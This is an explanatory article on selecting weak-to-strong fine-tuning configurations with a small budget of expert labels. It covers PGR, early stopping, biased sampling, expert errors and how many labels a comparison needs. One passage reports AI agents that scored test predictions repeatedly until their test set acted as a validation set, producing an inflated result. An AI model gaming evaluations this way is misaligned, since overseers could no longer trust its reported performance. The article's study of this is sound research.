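# Choosing weak-to-strong training configurations with a small set of trusted labels

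## Weak-to-strong training and why choosing a configuration takes trusted labels

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot replies is better, or what the best move is in a chess position. The less capable source, which may be a small model or a person who lacks the expertise for the task, is the weak supervisor. Its cheap and partly wrong answers are the weak labels, and the stronger model trained on them is the student. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this setup in 2023 as a stand-in for a problem they expected in the future, when people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could no longer judge reliably. The student has already learned a great deal in pretraining, its initial general training, so the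 hope is that it will learn the task from the weak labels without learning their mistakes.

Whether that happens depends partly on choices that a person or program makes about the training, such as how large each learning step should be, how long to train, and which weak labels to throw out. Some combinations produce a student much better than its supervisor, while others produce little more than a copy of it. Telling them apart requires some answers that are better than the weak labels, and those usually take an expert's time.

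### The 2023 experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, and reward modeling, which here means predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a human rater preferred.

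For a language task, the researchers split the dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half using the true labels. The weak supervisor then labeled the second half, which it had not seen, with probabilities instead of a yes or no. The researchers fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model, the ceiling model, on true labels to find out what it could do with perfect supervision. They then gave all three models the same test questions and marked their responses against the true answers.

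Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling model's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

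When the supervisor and the ceiling are fixed, this formula gives the more accurate student the higher PGR, so anyone choosing between students only needs their accuracies. Computing PGR would also require a ceiling model trained on a large set of true labels, which the chooser doesn't have. A point of PGR is a smaller difference than a point of accuracy. In the example above, 10 points of PGR correspond to 2 points of accuracy.

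With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It ranged from near zero to above 40% on chess and was usually about 10% on reward modeling.

### What there is to choose

A configuration is one complete set of training choices, including the method and when to stop. Some of these choices are routine, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the number of examples per update, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modeling. They updated the model after every 32 examples on the language tasks and chess, and after every 220 on reward modeling.

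The loss function, the formula for the error that training minimizes, mattered much more. The plain version penalizes the student for departing from the weak label. The researchers also tried adding a confidence term, which makes the target a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's answer rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than the plain loss. The open-source research group EleutherAI later tried a similar term with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The term beat the plain loss on 16 of 21 datasets, which EleutherAI treated as weak evidence of a typical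 benefit (a one-sided test on the average difference gave p = 0.135).

A configuration can also filter the weak labels before training. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when around 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much larger gains from filtering. They trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether a given weak label was right. For a student of 13 billion parameters, average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks was 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the labels the network rated highest, and 81.2% after training on true labels. However, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in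 Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, warn that discarding wrong labels may leave a poorer set of questions and produce a student that does badly on hard ones.

Even the number of weak labels is a choice, and more is not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments with language models in which adding examples labeled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

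So no recipe is safe to adopt without testing, and the number of options grows quickly. Three learning rates, two losses, three filters and ten stopping points make 180 configurations.

### What the right stopping point was worth

When to stop training is the choice whose effect has been measured most clearly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the old technique of early stopping as monitoring the model's errors on examples kept out of training and halting when those errors stop falling. Neural networks can fit wrong labels, but only after many rounds of training, so early stopping tends to help little when the labels are clean and becomes crucial when they are noisy.

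The errors in weak labels follow patterns that a capable student can learn. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy on the true labels rise at first and then start dropping well before the end of a single epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's error patterns, not memorizing examples over repeated passes.

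They then compared ways of choosing the stopping point. On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the best accuracy on the true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping by accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore achieved about a third of the gain from using true labels. On reward modeling, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points over training to the end. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, as in the example above, these differences in PGR equal 3, 2 and 1 points of accuracy. Such gains are worth having but hard to detect with a few hundred expert answers.

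The choices also interact. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points with the plain loss but only about 5 with the confidence term. Choosing the stopping rule first and the loss afterwards may therefore give a poor combination.

The researchers call stopping by true labels "cheating". The rule uses the correct answers to the test questions to decide when to end training, and nobody has those answers in the situation the experiment imitates. Anyone who had enough of them could train on them directly, without the weak supervisor. The researchers say the rule is not a valid method, but they present its gains as a sign of what a better stopping rule might recover.

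The best step was also chosen and scored with the same labels. Accuracy measured on a limited number of questions varies by chance, and the highest of many measurements is likely to be high partly by luck. According to a footnote, the best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason, so the gains of 15, 10 and 5 points are probably a little too high.

The researchers acknowledge in another footnote that they scored students against the true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, and tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. This precaution is reasonable for benchmarks that come with answers, but it does not carry over to a task without them.

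These results are from 2023 and the models are now old, but later work has found the same rise and fall. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, trained a small image-style network on 20,000 artificial examples labeled by a supervisor that was 85% accurate. The student came close to perfect accuracy early on, then got worse with further training. In their experiments, accuracy often fell to near the supervisor's level or below it. They suggest, but have not proved, that the student fits the correct labels first, after which the mislabeled examples account for most of the remaining error and start to dominate the updates.

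*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 60 ordinary fine-tuning runs on mathematics, whose labels did not come from a weak supervisor. Picking the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that answered the most of about 300 validation examples correctly gained 0.01 percentage points over keeping the last one, with an uncertainty interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Picking by validation loss, a common substitute for accuracy, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. So when the training labels are good, the last checkpoint is hard to beat, and choosing by a poor measure can be worse than not choosing. In weak-to-strong training, a poor measure is still a risk, but the last checkpoint is no longer a safe default.

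### Why the weak labels cannot settle it

Weak labels are plentiful, but choosing the student that agrees with them most often can favor one that copies the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that copies every answer agrees with the weak labels 100% of the time and is 70% accurate. A second student keeps 660 of the supervisor's right answers and overturns 200 of its 300 wrong ones, so it is 86% accurate but agrees with the weak labels only 76% of the time. Of its 240 disagreements, 200 are corrections and 40 are new mistakes, but scoring against the weak labels counts all 240 as errors. Choosing by agreement would therefore select the less accurate student, and collecting more weak labels would not fix this. Burns and colleagues found that, after plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than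 the supervisors were right, which can only happen if the students reproduce some of the errors.

A student's agreement with the weak labels still carries some information. Most weak labels are usually right, so a student that agrees with them half the time on yes-or-no questions has probably learned nothing, and using weak labels to decide when to stop training did beat training to the end. But agreement cannot distinguish a good student from one that is only good at imitating the weak labels, and those are the candidates left once the failures are removed. Unlabeled examples do not solve this problem either. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a class of simple learners, even an unlimited supply can leave the choice undecided.

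*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) tuned the ceiling model on a validation set and gave the student the same settings, because the student's trainers would have no access to true labels. But the ceiling model itself needs true labels, so the student's settings still depend on them, though less visibly. It is also doubtful that settings that suit clean labels suit faulty ones. For example, the best time to stop training may differ.

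### Three uses for a trusted label

Usually, a budget will pay for some expert answers, but only a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand. These answers are called trusted labels. Experts make mistakes, so "trusted" means only that the labels are the best available record of the truth.

Machine learning researchers typically split labeled data into training, validation and test sets. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the training data. The researcher then compares the finished candidates on the validation data, without adjusting them further, and keeps one. After every choice is made, the researcher uses the test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. Researchers keep the sets separate because a model tends to look better on data used to train or select it.

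Weak-to-strong training complicates this, since each set can hold either true or weak labels. EleutherAI used the usual arrangement in its experiments. It trained the supervisor on true labels and the student on weak labels, used a further set of weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and used true labels for the final evaluation. After seeing how much results varied between tasks, the group concluded that people supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set" with a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

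A trusted label can therefore be used for training, selection or checking. In training, it can join the weak labels as a correct example or help train a filter to identify which weak labels are correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained such a filter on true labels from a different, well-labeled benchmark, which not every task has. In selection, a trusted label helps decide which configuration wins, and the labels set aside for this are the selection set. The labels set aside for checking, the checking set, stay unused until the choice is final and then help estimate the winner's accuracy.

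The three uses compete for the same labels. *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) describes part of this conflict for ordinary training, where a larger validation set gives a less noisy estimate but leaves fewer examples to train on. Using the same labels twice changes what their scores mean. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand, but the team acknowledged that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

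Someone who uses all 600 of their expert labels to choose a student will choose better, but will have no unbiased estimate of that student's accuracy. Keeping all 600 for evaluation gives a fairly precise estimate, but they then have to choose the student by guesswork or by its agreement with the weak labels.

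## Which examples to give to experts, and how reliable the labels must be

Someone has to pick the 600 questions for the experts before dividing their answers between choosing a configuration and checking it. The answers help only if a student that does well on those questions also does well on the cases it will handle in use. For a model that screens hospital referrals, those cases are the referrals doctors will send, including the vague and badly written ones.

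### Drawing the sample

The simplest approach is to collect a large pool of realistic, unlabeled cases and draw from it at random, so that every case has the same chance of going to an expert. On average, a student's accuracy on the sample then equals its accuracy on the pool, and nobody has to know in advance what makes a case hard. Chance error remains, and a small sample can miss rare kinds of case, but the sampling does not favor one student over another. Choosing the most informative examples instead can save labels, but it requires correcting the scores for the uneven sampling.

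The sample that experts label tends to drift toward easy questions. Experts skip a question that would take them an afternoon, or the organizers reuse an old dataset because its answers are easy to verify. Suppose configuration A produces a student that correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, while B's student correctly answers 90% and 70%. If 60% of the questions in use are easy, B is the better choice, but if 90% of the questions the experts label are easy, A will score higher on the sample.

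| Share of easy questions | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (in use) | 79% | 82% |
| 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% (in the labeled set) | 91% | 88% |

Labeling ten times as many questions with the same 90/10 mix would only make the wrong choice more certain. Someone who knows the true mix can correct the comparison by weighting easy and hard questions 60 to 40. But only 60 of 600 labels would be for hard questions, and those 60 would carry 40% of the weight.

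Questions that the experts cannot settle can be safely dropped only if they could not change which student wins. Suppose the experts give up on 60 of the 600 questions, and A's student leads by 12 correct answers on the other 540. Counting how often the two students' answers differ on those 60 takes no labels. If they differ on 8, the true answers could not reverse the lead. If they differ on 30, the true answers could reverse it, and dropping the 60 questions means assuming that they wouldn't.

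### Easy labels and hard targets

Difficulty matters especially in weak-to-strong training, because the hard cases are the reason for using it. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned chess models on easy puzzles only, with true labels instead of weak ones. The models did well on a test set of mixed difficulty, and better than they had without fine-tuning. On the hard puzzles alone, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse, which the average score would not have shown.

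Researchers have disagreed about how far training on easy examples carries over to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a model shown third-grade problems in its prompt did almost as well on college problems as one shown college problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less carry-over. They sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on the results of thousands of language models, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The gains were largest on neighboring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions did not reliably help on easy ones either, so a trusted set of only hard questions would also mislead.

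Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured difficulty. The earlier work used human measures such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found hardly match what is hard for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics benchmark, and the same measure gave −0.28 on another benchmark. Asking experts to include some hard examples is therefore a poor substitute for random sampling, because examples that look hard to an expert may be easy for the student, and vice versa.

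A team that has no labels from the target task may not notice a failure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods that use labels only for easy tasks, or no labels. The models had to recognize correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. No method was reliable across all the tests. Weak-to-strong training was not among the methods, but it has failed under similar conditions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photograph.

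### When the labels come from a neighboring dataset

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the chooser's situation. It concerns reward models, which judge chatbot replies. For each of six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter student on weak labels from a small supervisor. They then tested the student on held-out examples from the same dataset (in-domain) and on the other two datasets in its category, which it had not seen (out-of-domain). With two model families, Llama and Qwen, this gave 12 in-domain and 24 out-of-domain results for each method.

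They compared four methods. The first was plain training on the weak labels, and the second used the confidence term described earlier. In the third, SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model then picks the label. The fourth was their own method, ANCHOR, which penalizes the strong model when its internal representations drift from those of the pretrained model. For comparison, they also trained the same strong model on true labels from each test dataset. The table gives each method's average shortfall from that comparison model, in percentage points of accuracy.

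| Method | In-domain shortfall | Out-of-domain shortfall | Part due to weak supervision (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence term | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

To get the last column, Le and colleagues used the large model trained on true labels from the student's own dataset. Its shortfall on the new dataset is the transfer loss, the cost of learning from a different dataset even with true labels. Whatever the student loses beyond that is the weak-supervision loss:

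shortfall = (accuracy with true labels from the new dataset − accuracy with true labels from the old one) + (accuracy with true labels from the old dataset − student's accuracy)

For example, one test used Anthropic Helpful data to evaluate the Llama student trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3. The large model reached 72.64% with true labels from Anthropic Helpful and 60.98% with true labels from HelpSteer3, a transfer loss of 11.66 points. The plain student reached 54.42%, so the weak-supervision loss was another 6.56 points. The transfer loss averaged 5.22 points across all the out-of-domain tests.

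The transfer loss is the same for every method trained on a given dataset, so reducing it requires training examples closer to the target. The choice of method affects only the weak-supervision loss, and ranking methods by in-domain labels can give the wrong order. When the Llama student learned from HelpSteer3, plain training beat the confidence term on HelpSteer3 itself, 75.74% to 71.91%, but lost on the other two helpfulness datasets, 54.42% to 61.02% on Anthropic Helpful and 68.69% to 71.53% on UltraFeedback. Someone choosing by expert labels from HelpSteer3 would have picked plain training by almost 4 points, then lost 6.6 points if the real requests resembled Anthropic Helpful. The standard deviations over three runs were all below one point, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation.

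Using held-out data from the training dataset to decide when to stop was also unreliable. With HelpSteer3 as the training dataset, it raised the Llama student's accuracy on the two other datasets by 2.3 and 1.5 points, but lowered the Qwen student's by 3.1 and 0.8 points.

The datasets differ in several ways, so the results don't show which difference caused the transfer loss. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 rather than people. Some of the loss may reflect different ideas of a good reply. Someone choosing a configuration would have the same problem if their experts judged replies by different standards than the eventual users, even with a random sample.

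### Random mistakes by experts

Now suppose the questions are right but the experts sometimes answer them wrongly. Take two students, A and B, answering yes-or-no questions, and let the expert be wrong on a share e of them, regardless of which student is right. When the students give the same answer, a wrong label changes both scores equally and leaves the difference alone. When only A is right, a correct label gives A the point and a wrong label gives it to B. On average, each such question adds (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e to A's lead. Each question that only B gets right subtracts the same amount. So:

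expected measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

With a label error rate of 10%, a true difference of 3 points shrinks to 2.4, and with 25% it shrinks to 1.5. At 50%, the labels are no better than coin flips and the difference vanishes. At error rates below 50%, the better student still has the higher expected score, but its lead is harder to tell from chance. Label errors don't change the number of questions on which the students differ, so the chance error stays about the same while the lead shrinks.

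Expert errors also change a student's measured accuracy. If the experts err at rate e, a student that is right on a share p of the questions scores e + (1 − 2e)p on average. With a 10% error rate, a student that is 86% accurate scores 78.8% on average. This matters little for choosing between two students but a lot for reporting the chosen one's accuracy.

### Mistakes that experts share with the weak supervisor

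Random errors in the experts' labels shrink the measured gap between two students, but errors that follow the supervisor's can change which student comes out ahead. In the 1,000-question example, one student copied its supervisor and was 70% accurate, and the other was 86% accurate. They differed on 240 questions, of which the better student got 200 right and the copy got 40. If the experts mislabel 45% of the 300 questions that the supervisor got wrong, and none of the others, the better student's expected lead on the 200 questions falls to 200 × (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 20 answers. The copy still leads by 40 on the other 40 questions, so it scores 2 points higher overall, although it is really 16 points worse. These experts are wrong on 13.5% of all the questions. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, the better student would still have led by almost 12 points.

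When the student and the copy are closer in accuracy, it takes fewer repeated mistakes by the experts to hide the difference. If a student corrects 60 of the supervisor's answers and spoils 40, it is 2 points better than the copy, but that lead is hidden if the experts repeat just over a sixth of the mistakes the student corrected.

Experts may repeat the supervisor's mistakes because the same questions are misleading to both, or because they saw its answers before giving their own. Hiding the weak labels and the students' answers from the experts removes the second cause at no extra cost. Labels can also contain mistakes made by a model that helped produce them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of 1,047 reference answers for medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with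 the audit in all seven cases they reviewed. For one flagged answer, GPT-4 seems to have mixed up hemoglobin and albumin when extracting a value from the patient's record, and a student that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

### One label each, or several

Even though experts make errors, a single label per example is usually enough when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two answers). Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, the chance of picking the better classifier is highest with one label on each of as many examples as possible. Asking three experts about each question and taking the majority answer is therefore usually a waste of labels.

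If each expert errs independently on 20% of the questions, a majority of three errs on 10.4%. This raises the factor 1 − 2e above from 0.60 to 0.79, so the measured difference becomes 1.32 times as large. But the same budget covers a third as many questions, which makes the chance error about 1.73 times as large (√3). In general, using three labels per question multiplies the difference by 1 + 2e(1 − e), which cannot exceed 1.5, so the gain is always smaller than the increase in chance error.

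This argument is only approximate, and the full proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also numerically checked almost five billion combinations of settings, including ones with very small samples, and found no real exception. They conjecture that the result holds for budgets of every size.

The result depends on the examples being a random sample, extra unlabeled examples being cheap, and each label being more likely right than wrong. The labels must also be at least as accurate on the questions that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. Voting must not help mainly on the questions that only the better classifier gets right.

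The assumption about accuracy fails when experts share the supervisor's mistakes. In the example above, their labels were right 55% of the time on the questions that only the better student got right, and 100% of the time on those that only the copy got right. Labeling more questions once each would then make the wrong choice more likely, but taking a majority vote of several experts on each question could help. If the experts erred independently, a majority of seven would be right about 61% of the time on the first group of questions, just enough to put the better student ahead. But seven expert labels per question are very expensive, and voting fails if most experts get the same questions wrong, so it is better to prevent the shared mistakes.

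Dorner and Hardt also make an exception when precise accuracy matters more than the ranking, as it does for a checking set. They leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. They still advise getting several labels on a small initial sample, to find unclear instructions before the main labeling starts. That sample can also be used to estimate the error rate. Two experts who each err independently on 10% of yes-or-no questions will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them, so 18% disagreement suggests an error rate of about 10%. Mistakes that both experts make will not show up as disagreement.

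### How often expert labels are wrong

Recent audits have found many errors in benchmarks, even in questions written by experts. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions written by specialists. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some repairs fixed ambiguous or incomplete questions rather than wrong answers. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version. One careful check may not be enough. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert found 16 more invalid questions in a set of school mathematics problems that other researchers had already cleaned.

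When choosing between configurations, label errors matter mainly if they change the ranking. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they did, in tests of systems that turn questions into database queries. Database experts found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark and 62.8% in another. Jin and colleagues corrected a random 100 examples from the larger set behind the first benchmark and retested 16 systems on them. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. With 100 examples, systems with similar scores can easily swap places, but a 19-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

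Label errors did less damage in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026). About a third of the images in one part of a hard image benchmark had no correct label, yet rescoring that part moved each of the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the choice is safe.

These benchmarks are unusually hard or intricate, so their error rates may not apply to another task. Anyone with a few hundred trusted labels should have a second expert recheck some of them. Rechecking the examples that models get wrong finds errors quickly. Among the ordinary photographs that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% overall. But this method can favor the model whose errors were used to choose the examples. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review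 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed 86 of the 202 physics questions as flawed. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. The lead may have grown partly because the review removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. When comparing two students, it is fairer to recheck a random share of the labels, or every question on which the students differ, regardless of which student the current label agrees with.

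## How many labels it takes to compare two configurations

Even with a random sample and perfect labels, a student's score depends partly on which examples happened to be drawn. A student that is right on 75% of all cases might get 80 of 100 sampled examples right, or only 70. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the student's true accuracy and n is the number of labels. If the true accuracy is 75%, the standard error with 100 labels is about 4.3 points. The measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true accuracy 95% of the time, so it could easily be from 67% to 83%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. With 600 labels, the standard error is still 1.8 points.

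The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that related questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping. Ten questions about one patient's referral give less information than one question about each of ten patients.

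If two students with 75% accuracy each answer a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.1 points. A true difference of 2 points would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

### Scoring both students on the same examples

Testing both students on the same examples is much better. Examples that both get right or both get wrong change the two scores equally, so only the examples that exactly one student gets right affect which student scores higher. Their share of all examples is the discordance rate, d.

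To see how much this helps, give each example a value of +1 if only student A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is A's measured lead, and on average it equals the true difference in accuracy, Δ. Squaring the values turns every −1 into +1, so the average square is d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or d − Δ². With n examples:

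standard error of the lead = √((d − Δ²)/n)

Suppose A really is better. For A to come out ahead 95% of the time, its true lead must be 1.645 standard errors, because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard errors below its center. Calling this number z and solving for n gives:

n ≈ z²(d − Δ²)/Δ²

If A is truly 2 points more accurate than B and the discordance rate is 10%, then only A is right on 6% of examples and only B is right on 4%. The formula gives about 670 labels for this case. In a sample of that size, only A would be right about 40 times and only B about 27 times. If the students' errors were independent and each student was about 75% accurate, the discordance rate would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%, and the same comparison would take about 2,500 labels.

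The table shows how many labels give a 95% chance of the right order.

| True difference | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,350 | 2,700 | 5,400 | 10,100 |
| 1.5 points | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| 2 points | 340 | 670 | 1,350 | 2,500 |
| 3 points | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,100 |

These discordance rates are illustrative, and the right one depends on the task and the students. Doubling the rate doubles the number of labels needed, and halving the true difference roughly quadruples it. Large differences therefore take few labels to detect. The student that copied its supervisor and the one that was 16 points better differed on 24% of questions, so about two dozen correct labels would usually be enough to rank them correctly.

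Random mistakes by the experts raise all these numbers. A 10% error rate shrinks a 2-point difference to 1.6 points, which raises the number of labels needed from 670 to about 1,050. Comparing more than two students also takes more labels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to such comparisons.

A smaller set is still useful. In the 2-point example, the better student scores higher about 86% of the time with 300 labels and about 74% of the time with 100. Picking the higher scorer on 300 labels therefore loses 2 points about 14% of the time, an average loss of about 0.3 points.

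### When the difference has to be statistically significant

The usual significance test for two models scored on the same examples is McNemar's test. It uses only the discordant examples. If the students were equally accurate, each of these examples would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The test checks whether the split is too uneven for coin tosses:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

Here b is the number of examples that only A got right, and c is the number that only B got right. If the students were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold for significance. On 600 labels, a split of 36 to 24 gives A a 2-point lead but a value of only 2.4. Those 60 examples would have to split at least 38 to 22 for the difference to be significant.

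The 3.84 threshold is an approximation that works poorly when few examples are discordant. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, uses exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant examples. With 200 labels and 20 discordant examples, the split must be at least 15 to 5 to be significant, which is a lead of 5 percentage points.

Planning for a significant result also requires choosing the test's power, which is how often it should detect a difference when one exists. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, z² in the formula becomes (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8. This nearly triples every number in the table, for example from 670 labels to about 1,950.

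*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) simulated the same case, a 2-point difference with 10% discordance. The test detected the difference only about 25% of the time with 500 examples, and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. With 500 examples, the significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average.

But with the same 500 examples, the better student would still score higher about 92% of the time. Someone who has to choose between two students, and has no other reason to prefer either, should take the one with the higher score even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Significance matters more when switching is expensive or when someone wants to claim that one method beats another.

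### How many labels a gain in PGR takes

Researchers often report weak-to-strong gains in PGR, which have to be converted into accuracy before using the table:

difference in accuracy = difference in PGR × (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the ceiling model is 15 points more accurate than the supervisor, 10 points of PGR equal 1.5 points of accuracy. At a discordance rate of 10%, ranking two configurations that far apart correctly 95% of the time takes about 1,200 labels, and getting a significant result with 80% power takes about 3,500. Burns and colleagues gained roughly 10 points of PGR on language tasks by using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training.

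The 15-point gap is an illustration, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on it. With a gap of 30 points, the same gain in PGR equals 3 points of accuracy, and ordering the two configurations correctly takes about 300 labels. With a gap of 5 points, it equals half a point and takes about 10,800 labels. A good supervisor therefore makes configurations harder to tell apart, although choosing the wrong one then loses less accuracy. Without a ceiling model, it is simpler to decide from the start how many points of accuracy would justify the expert time.

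### How often similar models differ

Models tend to get the same examples wrong, which lowers the discordance rate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, one model in a pair was right and the other wrong on 15% of the images. If their errors had been independent, this discordance rate would have been 38%.

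The discordance rate was lower still, at 2.5%, among twenty randomly chosen network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. The designs averaged 96.8% accuracy, so independent errors would have given a rate of about 6%. Rates this low are partly due to very accurate models having few errors to differ on.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. At 75% accuracy, this implies a discordance rate of about 19%, half the rate that independent errors would give. A 2-point difference would then take about 1,270 labels.

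Some of that variance comes from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging over several answers reduces it without any new labels. In Wang's example of a benchmark with 164 programming problems, two typical models would have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored the pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Averaging doesn't help if the student gives the same yes-or-no answer each time it is asked a given question.

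None of these studies measured weak-to-strong students. Two students that start from the same pretrained model and learn from mostly the same weak labels may well be more alike than two unrelated language models, so 10% is a reasonable planning figure. On yes-or-no questions, though, the chooser can measure the discordance rate on unlabeled examples before paying any experts, instead of relying on that figure. Exactly one student is right whenever their answers differ, so the discordance rate is the rate at which they disagree.

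With more than two possible answers, the students can disagree and both be wrong, so the rate of disagreement is an upper limit on the discordance rate. The two rates may be close, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer.

### Small validation sets in practice

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, raised the problem of small validation sets in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Researchers simulated this setting by hiding most of a dataset's training labels, but they often kept the whole validation set for tuning. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they might train on 1,000 labels and tune on about 7,000. In practice, anyone with that many labels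 would use most of them for training.

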